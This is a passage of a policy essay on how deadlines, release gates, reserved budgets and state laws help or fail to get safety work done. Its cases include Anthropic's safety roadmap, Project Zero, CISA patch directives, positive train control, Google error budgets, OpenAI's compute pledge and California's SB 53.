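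An outside review of a different Anthropic document shows why independent checks matter. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February Risk Report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, a survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Nobody appears to have published a similar review of the roadmap. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review about once a year, but only of whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

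Self-reporting can still be useful. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote in August that he had been wrong to be skeptical of the new reports, because Anthropic was revealing alarming information it did not have to disclose. Embedded evaluators may now be able to check more of what Anthropic leaves out. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access by October and will publish its risk assessments. The team could also compare a few finished goals with Anthropic's internal records.

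Seven closed goals are too few to show how reliably Anthropic meets its deadlines. A company with a 50% chance of meeting each deadline would still meet at least five out of seven about 23% of the time. The goals also differ in difficulty. Two were due only five weeks after the policy took effect, and Anthropic had said it was highly confident of meeting both. A company can produce an excellent record by publishing only goals it has nearly finished.

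The log can't show that the public dates made anyone work faster either, because Anthropic might have done the same work without them. Anthropic could test for this effect by comparing roadmap goals with similar safety projects that have only internal deadlines. If the public dates work as a forcing function, the roadmap goals should slip less often than the other projects when a product release approaches. The test would be fairer if Anthropic chose at random which projects to announce.

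### A delay without a pledge

Anthropic has since slowed down without a general pledge to do so. On November 30, 2026, Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that the company had delayed the start of its next model's main training by six weeks or more, from November to January, to improve security first. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

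Amodei describes Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but now wants companies to slow down enough to develop AI safely. The delay is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back a model after dropping the pledge. But it is a much smaller sacrifice than the multi-year pause Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, and Anthropic chose its length.

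Two of the roadmap's open goals, automated attack investigations and central records of AI development, are due on January 1, 2027, the same month that training is expected to begin. Version 3.0 of the policy does not require Anthropic to finish either goal before training starts.

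## Do expiry dates and outside deadlines get safety work finished?

Deadlines work best when missing one has a consequence that the people doing the work can't cancel. One Google team gives software makers a time limit before it publishes the details of the flaws it reports, and they have repaired about 97% of those flaws in time. US government agencies, which have faced no penalty for missing a repair date, do better than other organizations but still miss many of their dates. American railroads finished installing an automatic braking system five years after the law's first deadline because Congress postponed it.

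### What makes a deadline bind

The economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), studied how people can gain by limiting their own choices. In a 1984 article he described a clinic in Denver that treated cocaine users. A doctor who was a patient there could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to the addiction and leave it with the clinic. The clinic tested patients at random times and mailed the doctor's letter if the doctor tested positive.

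The arrangement is hard to escape, and a relapse could cost the patient his career. The clinic runs the tests itself instead of asking him how he is doing. A positive test is a clear trigger, and the clinic then posts the letter unless someone stops it. The patient can't, because the clinic holds the letter.

The same five tests apply to a deadline for safety work. Is it clear when the deadline has passed? What happens if nobody acts? Who can grant a waiver, meaning permission to miss the requirement or extend its deadline? What does an organization give up by using the waiver? Who checks that the work was done?

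*Commitment Devices*, a research review by Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2010), separates hard commitments from soft ones. The 2009 working paper defines soft commitments as those with only psychological consequences. The letter is a hard commitment, while Anthropic's self-set dates are mostly soft.

People rarely bind themselves in this way, which leaves outsiders to set the date. Laibson (2015) calls commitment "a problematic prediction" of the theory of present bias, because "we see so little of it in the economy". One explanation is that naive procrastinators, like the manager in O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, see no reason to bind themselves.

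### Broken parts on airliners

An airliner with a broken part may take off only if the part is on the aircraft's minimum equipment list. This list, which the airline draws up within limits set by the regulator, states which parts can be out of order, for how long, and with what precautions. Under US rules, category B repairs must be finished within three days, category C within ten and category D within 120, not counting the day the fault is recorded. Category A repairs each have their own limit. If the time runs out, the aircraft may not fly until mechanics have fixed the part.

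The airline loses the use of an expensive aircraft if it does nothing, so it has a commercial reason to finish the repair.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorize an airline to extend the deadlines for category B and C repairs on its own, but the airline must tell the agency within 24 hours. Airlines can't do this for categories A and D. European rules allow one extension, no longer than the original period, and only if events outside the airline's control prevented the repair, so a repair due within ten days can be delayed to 20 days at most. Neither regulators nor airlines appear to regularly publish figures on extensions and overruns, so the case for this system is based more on its design than on measured results.

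A time limit on a postponed repair doesn't prevent mistakes in operating the equipment before it is fixed. In 2007, a TAM airliner ran off a runway in São Paulo, and 199 people died. One of its thrust reversers, which help slow an aircraft after landing, had been out of use for four of the ten days allowed. Investigators thought the pilots had most likely left that engine's thrust lever in the wrong position, which kept the engine pushing the aircraft forward.

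In the other accident, an AirAsia airliner crashed into the Java Sea in December 2014, killing 162 people, after its crew mishandled a fault in the system that limits rudder movement. Indonesian investigators found 23 records of trouble with that system in the previous 12 months. Mechanics had repeatedly cleared the fault without finding the cracked solder joint that caused it. A limit on how long a repair may stay open has no effect if staff keep closing the repair and the fault keeps returning.

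### Exploited flaws in government computers

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. When the list began in November 2021, CISA's binding order *BOD 22-01* normally gave civilian federal agencies two weeks to repair a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw dated from before 2021. CISA granted no waivers, and an agency that couldn't repair a flaw in time had to take the affected system off its network.

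In June 2026, CISA replaced this order with BOD 26-04, which also covers flaws that aren't on the list. CISA (2026) says agencies must repair high-risk flaws quickly "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities." They must start following the new time limits by December 7, 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the government's program for certifying cloud services. The limits depend on four facts described in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

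| Can outsiders reach the system? | Can attackers automate the whole attack? | Control gained | Time limit if listed | Time limit if not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 60 days |
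| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Either | 14 days | Next major upgrade |

The last entry has no date, so an agency that never schedules an upgrade never misses a deadline. Mozilla's "later" label had the same problem. If the flaw later joins the list, however, a 14-day deadline applies. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, agrees with CISA that agencies have to set priorities, but objects that three of the four facts mostly measure how likely an outsider is to find the flaw, which gives a deep design fault in an internal system the lowest priority.

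The order's best feature is its check on compliance. The clock starts when CISA lists a flaw or when the agency's own scan records it on a government dashboard, whichever comes first. Starting the clock when an organization learns of a flaw would normally give it a reason not to look. Sistany argues that the dashboard prevents this, because scan results reach it automatically and CISA would notice if an agency scanned less.

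SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 order did not penalize agencies that missed its deadlines, which weakened the order. Cloud providers that sell to the government face a stricter rule because FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that are not following its matching requirements after March 7, 2027.

The best public figures on compliance are for the 2021 order and come from *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), which used internet scans of more than a million organizations by the security company Bitsight. Organizations had fixed 40% of the listed flaws by CISA's deadline, which was binding only on federal agencies. Those agencies fixed a 63% larger share on time than other organizations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. But they were still late with nearly half of the critical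 flaws that had a one-week limit, fixing 53.6% on time, compared with 34.2% for other organizations.

Edwards also found that half of listed flaws were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for unlisted ones. Much of that gap comes from which flaws get listed. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, against 30% of the others. Listed flaws closed 3.6 times as fast overall, but 2.6 times as fast among critical flaws and 1.8 times as fast among high-severity ones. For medium-severity flaws there was almost no difference. CISA also lists only flaws that have some remedy, and attackers are already using them, which gives every organization a reason to hurry. Most organizations in the data were under no obligation to meet the deadlines, so the remaining gap is better evidence that warnings help than that deadlines do.

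Comparing organizations bound by the order with others that had the same flaws but were not bound gives a better estimate of its effect. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, report that the share of listed flaws exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% at federal agencies. It fell by 31% at state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but were not bound by the order. If the share at federal agencies would have fallen by 31% anyway, the order and whatever came with it cut the remaining share by 59%.

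But the agencies also differed in other ways. They had the dashboard, and Edwards found that large organizations generally repair faster than small ones. A fairer test would compare agencies with other organizations of similar size on flaws that were not listed. If the agencies were no quicker to fix those, the deadline would explain most of the difference on listed flaws. All three writers worked at CISA or wrote for it, so an outside replication would also help.

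Sistany cites more recent figures from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. Organizations of all kinds fully fixed 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, while the number of cases to deal with grew by 78%, from about 296 million to 527 million. If the percentages apply to those cases, organizations fixed about 137 million, up from 112 million, but still fell further behind because setting a deadline doesn't give them more staff.

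### Ninety days until publication

Google's Project Zero looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor has 90 days from the report to offer users a fix. If it does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If it doesn't, the team publishes the details on day 90. A vendor that will have a fix ready within 14 more days can ask for that extra time. For flaws already under attack, the limit is seven days.

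Google Project Zero (2019, updated July 2025) reports what happened to 1,927 flaws since the 14-day extension became available in February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The other 60 became public without a fix. Vendors fixed 80% of the 298 flaws still open on day 90 in the next two weeks, which suggests that they took the final date seriously. These totals exclude reports that vendors declined to act on, which Project Zero publishes as "WontFix".

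MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that Google introduced the extension after a dispute over its publication of flaws that Apple and Microsoft had failed to fix in time. One vendor's monthly update had been due two days after a deadline. Google has allowed more time than the extension in only 10 of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that took 216 days.

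Before Google Project Zero set deadlines, its researchers let vendors choose the date. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. The team says one vendor later responded 40% faster and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Other things also changed in those years, and the team mostly reports flaws to large companies with their own security staff. A small company with an old product might not do nearly as well.

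The latest record is weaker, mainly because of Google's own products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists flaws reported in 2026, and by November 3 the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of them. Vendors had closed 37 in time and three within the extension, and six were overdue. Five of the six were in Google's Android system and Pixel phones, and the other was a Samsung flaw two days overdue. Half of the ten reports due on Google products were overdue, compared with one of the 36 due on everyone else's.

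Ten is a small number, and phone repairs can be slow. Still, the company is having trouble meeting the deadline it sets for the whole industry, and the public can see this because the company's own team publishes the list.

A vendor may have a repair ready long before the companies that build its software into their own products pass it on (Willis, 2025). Project Zero's 90-day limit applies only to the vendor's repair, but users aren't protected until those companies pass it on. To address this gap, since July 2025 Project Zero has announced each report within a week, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*).

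Publishing an unrepaired flaw could also help attackers. Google Project Zero replies that it usually publishes only one of the chain of flaws an attack needs, and that anyone able to build the rest could have found another flaw. It adds that a repair normally follows soon. This is plausible when only a few dozen flaws are published unrepaired in ten years. It would be less convincing if vendors often missed the deadline, or if AI tools made the rest of the chain easy to build.

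### Twelve years to stop a train

Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone without permission or run through a switch set the wrong way. The NTSB had recommended such systems since about 1970, but railroads had installed them on only a few lines. In September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal while its engineer was texting. It hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A month later, Congress required the system by December 31, 2015, on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals.

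Few railroads were going to meet the deadline. Systems built by different companies had to work on each other's trains, and railroads needed radio frequencies, thousands of antennas and software that nobody had run at that scale. As the date approached, several railroads warned that they would stop carrying passengers and some chemicals rather than break the law. In October 2015, Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018. Railroads that had installed all their equipment, trained enough staff and met other conditions could get up to two more years.

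Only four railroads had finished by the end of 2018, and most of the others used the extra time. On December 29, 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles of track that needed it.

The first deadline failed because the penalty was too drastic for Congress to accept. A shutdown would have hurt commuters and water treatment plants that needed chlorine, and the railroads knew it. The letter in Schelling's clinic, by contrast, harmed only the patient who had broken his promise. The revised law was easier to enforce because it set yearly milestones, required regular progress reports and imposed fines for falling behind, and because the FRA could judge each request for more time against written conditions.

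The five extra years contributed to a fatal crash. In December 2017, an Amtrak train took a curve near DuPont, Washington, at about 78 miles an hour where the limit was 30, and three people died. It was the first day of passenger service on a new route, and train control was not yet working there. In the meantime, the railroads could have reduced the risk more cheaply, for example by making trains slow down in stages well before the curve.

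Even so, the law got the system installed in 12 years, after nearly four decades of recommendations had achieved little. There were no similar railroads exempt from the law to compare with, and the technology had become cheaper by 2008. But it is hard to believe that railroads would have covered all that track by 2020 if the law hadn't required it.

### Which deadlines held

| | Aircraft parts | Exploited flaws, federal agencies | Project Zero | Train control |
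|---|---|---|---|---|
| When is time up? | A set number of days after the fault is recorded | A set number of days after listing or detection | 90 days after the report | A date in the law |
| If nobody acts | The aircraft stays on the ground | The agency is in breach | The flaw becomes public | Fines, or a halt to some traffic |
| Who can extend it? | The airline or regulator, within fixed limits | CISA, informally | Project Zero | Congress, later the FRA |
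| Cost of extra time | A report to the regulator, or proof of need | Explaining the case to CISA | A firm repair date within 14 days | In 2015 none, later proof of progress |
| Who checks? | The regulator inspects records | An automatic dashboard | Project Zero and the public | The FRA |
| Result | No regular public figures | About half of the most urgent repairs on time | 96.9% on time, with the extension | Finished five years late |

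The results in the last row can't be ranked directly because the jobs differ so much. A software vendor usually knows how to repair a flaw once it has a good description, and a mechanic can order a replacement part. The railroads had to make a new train control technology work across dozens of companies. AI safeguards that still need research are more like train control, so a series of dated steps would probably suit them better than one distant deadline.

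Project Zero's deadline also holds partly because the team can enforce it just by publishing, as it said it would. To enforce their deadlines, CISA would have to disconnect another agency's computers, and Congress would have had to let the trains stop.

### What the dates cost

A short deadline can produce a bad repair. Google Project Zero has seen first attempts that were incomplete or added a new flaw. Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90-Day Disclosure Policy* describes a 2020 change meant to encourage more thorough work. Project Zero would wait the full 90 days before publishing a flaw, even if the vendor fixed it early, and would not grant a new deadline for an incomplete repair. CISA temporarily takes a flaw off its list if the official update does more harm than the flaw. Its new three-day limit may make harmful updates more common. *CISA Directive Highlights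 Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the new timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that they assume a working repair already exists.

Installing a safeguard can be dangerous too. In February 2018, an Amtrak train ran into a parked freight train near Cayce, South Carolina, killing two Amtrak employees. The freight company CSX had switched off the signals on that stretch of track so that workers could install train-control equipment, and a crew had left a switch in the wrong position. The NTSB blamed CSX for not dealing with the risk of running trains without signals. It is unclear whether the deadline made CSX hurry.

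Dates also encourage people to complete the paperwork rather than the repair. Sistany warns that paperwork about deferred flaws is the part of the job outsiders can see, which makes it "the easiest to substitute" for repairs. AirAsia's mechanics cleared the rudder fault repeatedly, and each log entry looked like finished work, though the mechanics were not necessarily cheating.

Deadlines may do the most harm to work that has no deadline. Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others "that don't have a specific disclosure timeline", even though some of those flaws may be worse. By Kleinrock's conservation law, those other flaws then wait longer. The team responds that more researchers should set deadlines. That would stop vendors from favoring its reports, but if every report had the same 90 days, the dates would no longer help a vendor decide what to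 fix first.

Train control raises the same problem on a much larger scale. When the FRA wrote its rules in 2010, it estimated that train control would cost about 20 times as much as its safety benefits were worth. The NTSB counts more than 300 deaths since 1969 in accidents it investigated that train control could have prevented, or about six a year. Collisions at road crossings kill more than 200 people a year in the United States, and train control does little to prevent them. Nobody can show that the railroads would have spent the money on crossings instead. But a deadline set after a terrible accident tends to get the cause of that accident fixed, and work that would save more lives elsewhere doesn't count toward meeting it.

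An organization can check whether a deadline adds effort or diverts it from other safety work by recording the age of its undated safety tasks before it introduces the deadline and again a year later. If dated tasks close faster while undated ones age at the same rate as before, the deadline has probably added effort. If undated tasks age faster, some of the improvement came from effort diverted from them.

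## Do release gates and reserved budgets protect safety work?

Release gates and reserved budgets work best when the people who are short of time or money can't waive them. A gate stops a release until the safety work is done. A reserved budget sets aside time or money for that work before anyone can use it for something else. American nuclear companies have to put money for dismantling their reactors into funds they don't control, and those funds have mostly held up. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to alignment research but kept control of it, and people familiar with the work say the research team never got its share.

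### A safety check at the end of each sprint

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser put a release gate at the end of every sprint in SafetyScrum, the method they developed on their drone project. A Safety Master leads the whole team in reviewing the release and has the final say on whether it is safe enough. They created this role so that delivery deadlines would not crowd out safety. The Safety Master also leads the search for hazards and presses the team to schedule each safeguard close to the feature that needs it.

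A release fails the check if any of its features lacks a safeguard or has one that hasn't been properly tested. A team can also pass the check by restricting how people use the release and postponing the safeguard, as the drone team did when it banned overlapping routes.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser tried the method on only one project, and they don't describe any release that the Safety Master refused. It is therefore unclear how well the gate would be enforced if a customer were impatient for a release.

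NASA had a release gate that failed to stop shuttles from flying with a known safety problem. In July 1985, after a flight with serious seal damage, NASA placed a launch constraint on the shuttle's booster joints. No shuttle could fly until NASA resolved the problem or formally waived the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it for every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last. The process left a good record of each decision, but Mulloy was also responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule.

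### Google's error budget

Google's engineers use error budgets to gate feature releases. They set a reliability target for each service, and the error budget is the permitted shortfall. A target of 99.9% over 30 days allows about 43 minutes of outage (0.1% of 43,200 minutes). Developers can release new features as often as they like while some of the budget remains. Once failures exceed the budget, they stop releasing features and work on reliability.

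Suppose a service is down for 30 minutes on May 3 and 20 minutes on May 20. The 50-minute total is over the limit, so releases stop. They can start again on June 2, when the first outage is more than 30 days old and no longer counts.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a template for such a rule. It halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs, so the freeze doesn't delay the work it is meant to protect. Developers may keep working on features if the cause was outside their control, such as a company-wide network fault. A single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what to do.

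The freeze also makes outages less likely because, according to Thurgood, changes cause roughly 70% of them. The threat of a freeze gives developers who want to release features a reason to fix reliability problems early. This partly corrects the incentive in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a bonus for features draws effort away from work that nobody measures.

Google allows some flexibility. A bad outage can use up a month's budget in one day, and Google Cloud (2018) concedes that a month-long freeze "may not be acceptable". It advises teams to release much less often in that case. In separate examples from Google Cloud, reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the cause.

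There is little evidence on how often teams enforce the freeze. McCoy and Forsgren surveyed 572 people in the industry for *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (2020), 46% of whom used reliability targets. Of those, 90% said they took some action after missing a target. But that figure leaves out the one in ten who chose none of the options, and the most common answer was a non-disciplinary internal action, which could be anything from a meeting to a complete freeze.

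Another answer suggests that many teams don't apply the rule strictly. About 12% of those with targets had set their strictest one at 100%. A 100% target leaves no error budget, so under the rule a single failed request would stop every release. Google's *Implementing SLOs* describes a target that nobody uses to make decisions as one "without teeth". For a target to affect decisions, everyone involved has to approve it, the people responsible have to agree that they can meet it, and the organization has to commit to a written policy.

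An error budget would miss most safety debt, because a missing safeguard causes no outages before the accident. A safety version would have to count the postponed work itself. For example, a company could stop releasing features whenever more than five high-risk safety tasks were overdue. Managers would then be tempted to label fewer tasks as high-risk, so someone outside the team would have to check the labels.

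### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised that, over four years, it would put 20% of the compute it had already secured into solving the problem. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and a company's safety researchers compete with its product teams for it.

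The company disbanded the team less than a year later, after its two leaders resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20%. Researchers could ask for more compute between OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute".

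The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to argue for the team's share. If they were right, the promise had not worked as a reserved budget, because a team with one would not need an influential leader to keep defending it.

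The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. If a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes the promise, and the amount doubles annually, it will have 800 units in the fourth year. Setting aside 20 units a year would then take 2.5% of its compute, and setting aside five would take about 0.6%. A large share in 2023 could therefore become a very small one without the company breaking its promise.

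OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. That summer, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, five US senators asked whether the company would honor the pledge and, if not, what share of its compute went to safety. OpenAI replied that it was still upholding the pledge over multiple years, NDTV reported. It said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, and gave no figure for what it had spent.

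That answer is partly consistent with the original announcement, in which OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the compute for controlling superintelligent AI, and "safety" can also cover testing a current chatbot for offensive answers. A wider definition makes it easier to reach 20% without doing any of the research OpenAI first described. The four years end in July 2027, so the literal promise is not yet overdue. OpenAI appears never to have published an account that would let outsiders check whether it is keeping the promise.

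More safety researchers left in the following months. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight, including OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Two years later, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had moved more resources into safety while it paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new system that monitors the company's riskiest work. The 20% figure resembles the old pledge, but it is compute added to the work being monitored. If a risky project uses 100 units of compute, monitoring uses about 20 more, and if the project doubles in size, so does the monitoring. This protects monitoring better than a fixed amount would, as long as OpenAI keeps the system switched on. It doesn't protect research that isn't tied to a particular project.

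### Florida's condominium reserves

Before the Champlain Towers South collapse, Florida law required condominium associations to save for major repairs but let a majority of voting owners waive the requirement each year. The building's association had saved about $700,000 by the start of 2021, roughly 7% of what a consultant recommended.

Waiving reserve payments is tempting for owners who expect to move. Suppose a building with 100 apartments will need $6 million of structural repairs in 20 years. If the owners start saving now, each has to pay $250 a month, ignoring interest and inflation. If they waive the payments for the first ten years, the monthly cost rises to $500 for the next ten, and anyone who sells during the first ten years pays nothing.

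A Florida law passed in May 2022 requires associations for condominium buildings of three or more storeys to commission a study of their structural reserves at least every ten years. For budgets adopted from December 31, 2024, owners can no longer vote to skip or reduce the savings set out in the study, or to spend them on anything else. The rule covers items such as the roof, load-bearing walls, waterproofing and fire protection.

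The law came under pressure as soon as owners had to pay. Many associations had saved little for decades, so they needed money for overdue and future repairs at the same time. Some retired owners said they could not afford the new fees. In 2024, lawmakers let associations pause their reserve payments if a natural disaster had made the whole building uninhabitable. In June 2025, they gave associations another year to finish their first reserve study and let them meet the reserve requirement with loans or lines of credit if a majority of owners approved. Owners could also vote to pause or reduce contributions for up to two years to pay for repairs recommended by a required inspection.

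The pause for repairs does little to undermine the law's purpose, because the money still goes into the structure. A line of credit is a weaker substitute for savings because it lets owners borrow later, possibly after an engineer has found serious damage and the lender has become less willing to lend.

Owners can't undo the Florida rule by themselves, which is a large improvement on the annual vote. But they can pressure the legislature, as the railroads did over train control. It is too early to say whether the law has made buildings safer, and collapses are too rare to be a useful measure. A better measure would be how quickly associations complete the structural repairs that inspectors recommend.

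### Nuclear decommissioning funds

After a nuclear plant stops earning money, somebody still has to remove the radioactive parts and clean the site, which is expensive. The NRC, which regulates American reactors, therefore requires their owners to show in advance that they can pay. Most do this through trust funds that are separate from the company's assets and outside its control.

Owners must report on their funds at least every two years. The NRC also limits when they can spend the money. An owner may use 3% of the required minimum for planning and another 20% after permanently shutting down the reactor and submitting its plans. It can spend the rest only after giving the NRC a detailed cost estimate for the site.

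Keeping decommissioning money outside the company matters most when the company fails. The FirstEnergy businesses that owned and ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant filed for bankruptcy in 2018, and the plant's decommissioning fund went with the plant to the company that took over. In Britain, by contrast, electricity customers paid a levy from 1990 that ministers defended as money for decommissioning, but the state-owned Nuclear Electric received most of it as ordinary income and spent much of it building a new reactor, Sizewell B.

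A protected fund can still be too small. After the 2008 stock market crash, the NRC found shortfalls in the decommissioning funds of more than two dozen American reactors. In 2012, GAO compared the minimum amounts set by the NRC's formula with detailed cost estimates for 12 reactors. For five of them, the minimum was only 57% to 76% of the estimated cost. The NRC can also make exceptions to the limits on how a fund is spent. In 2015, it let the owner of the Vermont Yankee plant use part of its fund to manage spent fuel, over the state's objections.

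AI companies could borrow part of this design. A company could pay a cloud provider in advance for computing power and let an independent trustee allocate it to safety researchers, so that managers could not reclaim it at a quarterly budget meeting. However, the trustee would have to judge which safety research was worth funding, whereas engineers know roughly how to dismantle a reactor.

### A fixed share of engineers' time

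Software companies often set aside a fixed share of engineering time for reducing technical debt. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has described setting aside 25%. Google limits routine operations to half of its reliability engineers' time, so that they have time to fix the causes of operational problems. If operations take more than that, managers can send the extra work back to the developers who built the service, which gives those developers a reason to build more reliable software.

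Research has measured how much time teams spend on technical debt, but not whether reserving time to repay it works. Antonio Martini, Terese Besker and Jan Bosch surveyed 15 large organizations, where respondents estimated that they spent about 25% of development time managing the debt. Only about 7% of respondents tracked it methodically, so most teams could not have checked what this time achieved. In another study by the same researchers, 43 developers who reported regularly for seven weeks said debt wasted an average of 23% of their time. That suggests repayment could save a lot of time, but a team that reserves 20% of its week won't necessarily spend it on the debts that cause the most waste.

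A company could test whether reserved time protects safety work by giving it to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest six months later. If it works, old safety tasks should close faster in the first group during those six months. The company would also have to check how engineers used the time, because they may spend it on pleasant code cleanup and postpone difficult safety tests.

### Who can waive the rule?

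| Device | Who can waive or change it? | What happened under pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyScrum's gate | The Safety Master | The drone team passed by restricting flights |
| NASA's launch constraint | The manager of the booster project | He waived it for every later flight |
| Error budget | Senior managers | No good figures on how often teams freeze releases |
| OpenAI's compute pledge | OpenAI's leaders | The team got far less than 20%, according to Kahn's sources |
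| Florida's reserves | The state legislature | Lawmakers delayed and loosened some requirements |
| Decommissioning funds | The NRC | Some funds fell short, and the NRC allowed exceptions |
| Fixed time share | Usually the team's own managers | No good evidence |

The two reserves with an outside authority held up better than OpenAI's pledge, but they also differed in that lawmakers could specify in advance what the roof and reactor money would pay for, while OpenAI was funding open-ended research. The outside authorities also needed a clear amount to enforce. If OpenAI had given its 20% to a trustee without saying 20% of what, the trustee would have had the same trouble as the researchers.

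A gate and a reserve also make up for each other's weaknesses. A gate gives a team a reason to finish the work but no time to do it, so a team that reaches the end of a sprint with the safeguard half built will look for a waiver. A reserve provides time, but the team faces no consequence for wasting it. The drone team used something like both for its river-rescue demonstration. It planned more effort for testing than for building, and put optional features in the last of three sprints so that it could drop them if a new hazard appeared. When the team visited the site, it found that the takeoff area was so narrow that a drone might miss it and fall into the river. The team dealt with this new hazard early in the second sprint.

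### What a rigid reserve costs

Reserving time for safety work can waste some of that time, because the right amount of safety work changes from month to month. In the invented team from the discussion of queues, features use 85% of the team's capacity and safety tasks use 10%. When features always go first, a safety task takes about 128 days to finish, including the wait, and a feature takes about seven.

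Suppose the team reserves 12% of its time for safety, and neither kind of work can use the other's share. If tasks arrive and vary in length as before, the average time to finish one is 1 divided by the gap between the capacity reserved for that kind of work and the capacity it needs. Safety tasks now take 1 / (0.12 − 0.10), or 50 days, and features take 1 / (0.88 − 0.85), or about 33. Safety tasks finish much sooner than before, but features take more than four times as long. If the team did everything in order of arrival, both would take 20 days. The division is slower for both because capacity reserved for one kind of work sometimes goes unused while the other kind has a queue.

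The team can avoid some of this waste by letting features use the reserved time whenever no safety task is waiting. Features then finish sooner, and safety tasks still take about 50 days as long as the team switches back when one arrives. A strict reserve has an advantage in a crisis. If feature work rises to 95% of capacity, safety tasks still take 50 days and features are delayed instead, which people will notice because customers and product managers will complain.

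A reserve can also be flexible about which safety task gets the money. Florida's pause for repairs works this way, and a trustee for safety research could move compute from a failed project to a promising one. Letting managers move the money out of safety whenever priorities change is riskier, because something else will nearly always seem more urgent to them. If they need that power, they could be required to repay what they borrow by a fixed date, with releases stopping if they don't.

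## Can the law hold AI companies to their own safety plans?

Since January 1, 2026, California law has required the largest AI companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, but the company writes the framework and may revise it. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have paid a fine under the law. New York's version starts in January 2027, and the European Union has a stricter system with much larger fines.

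### From promise to duty

A voluntary promise binds a company only indirectly. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims, so officials could sue a company that advertised safety tests it never ran. But a company that openly dropped its promise would usually not be breaking the law.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) adds a direct duty for large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The duty applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what protections it then applies, and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part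 outside evaluators played in them.

New York's governor insisted on changes to the state's RAISE Act before it took effect. The amendments, signed in March 2026, brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main duty, as the law firm Davis Polk summarizes it, is to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

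In the EU, the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a safety framework, follow it, and send the full text to the EU's AI Office. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

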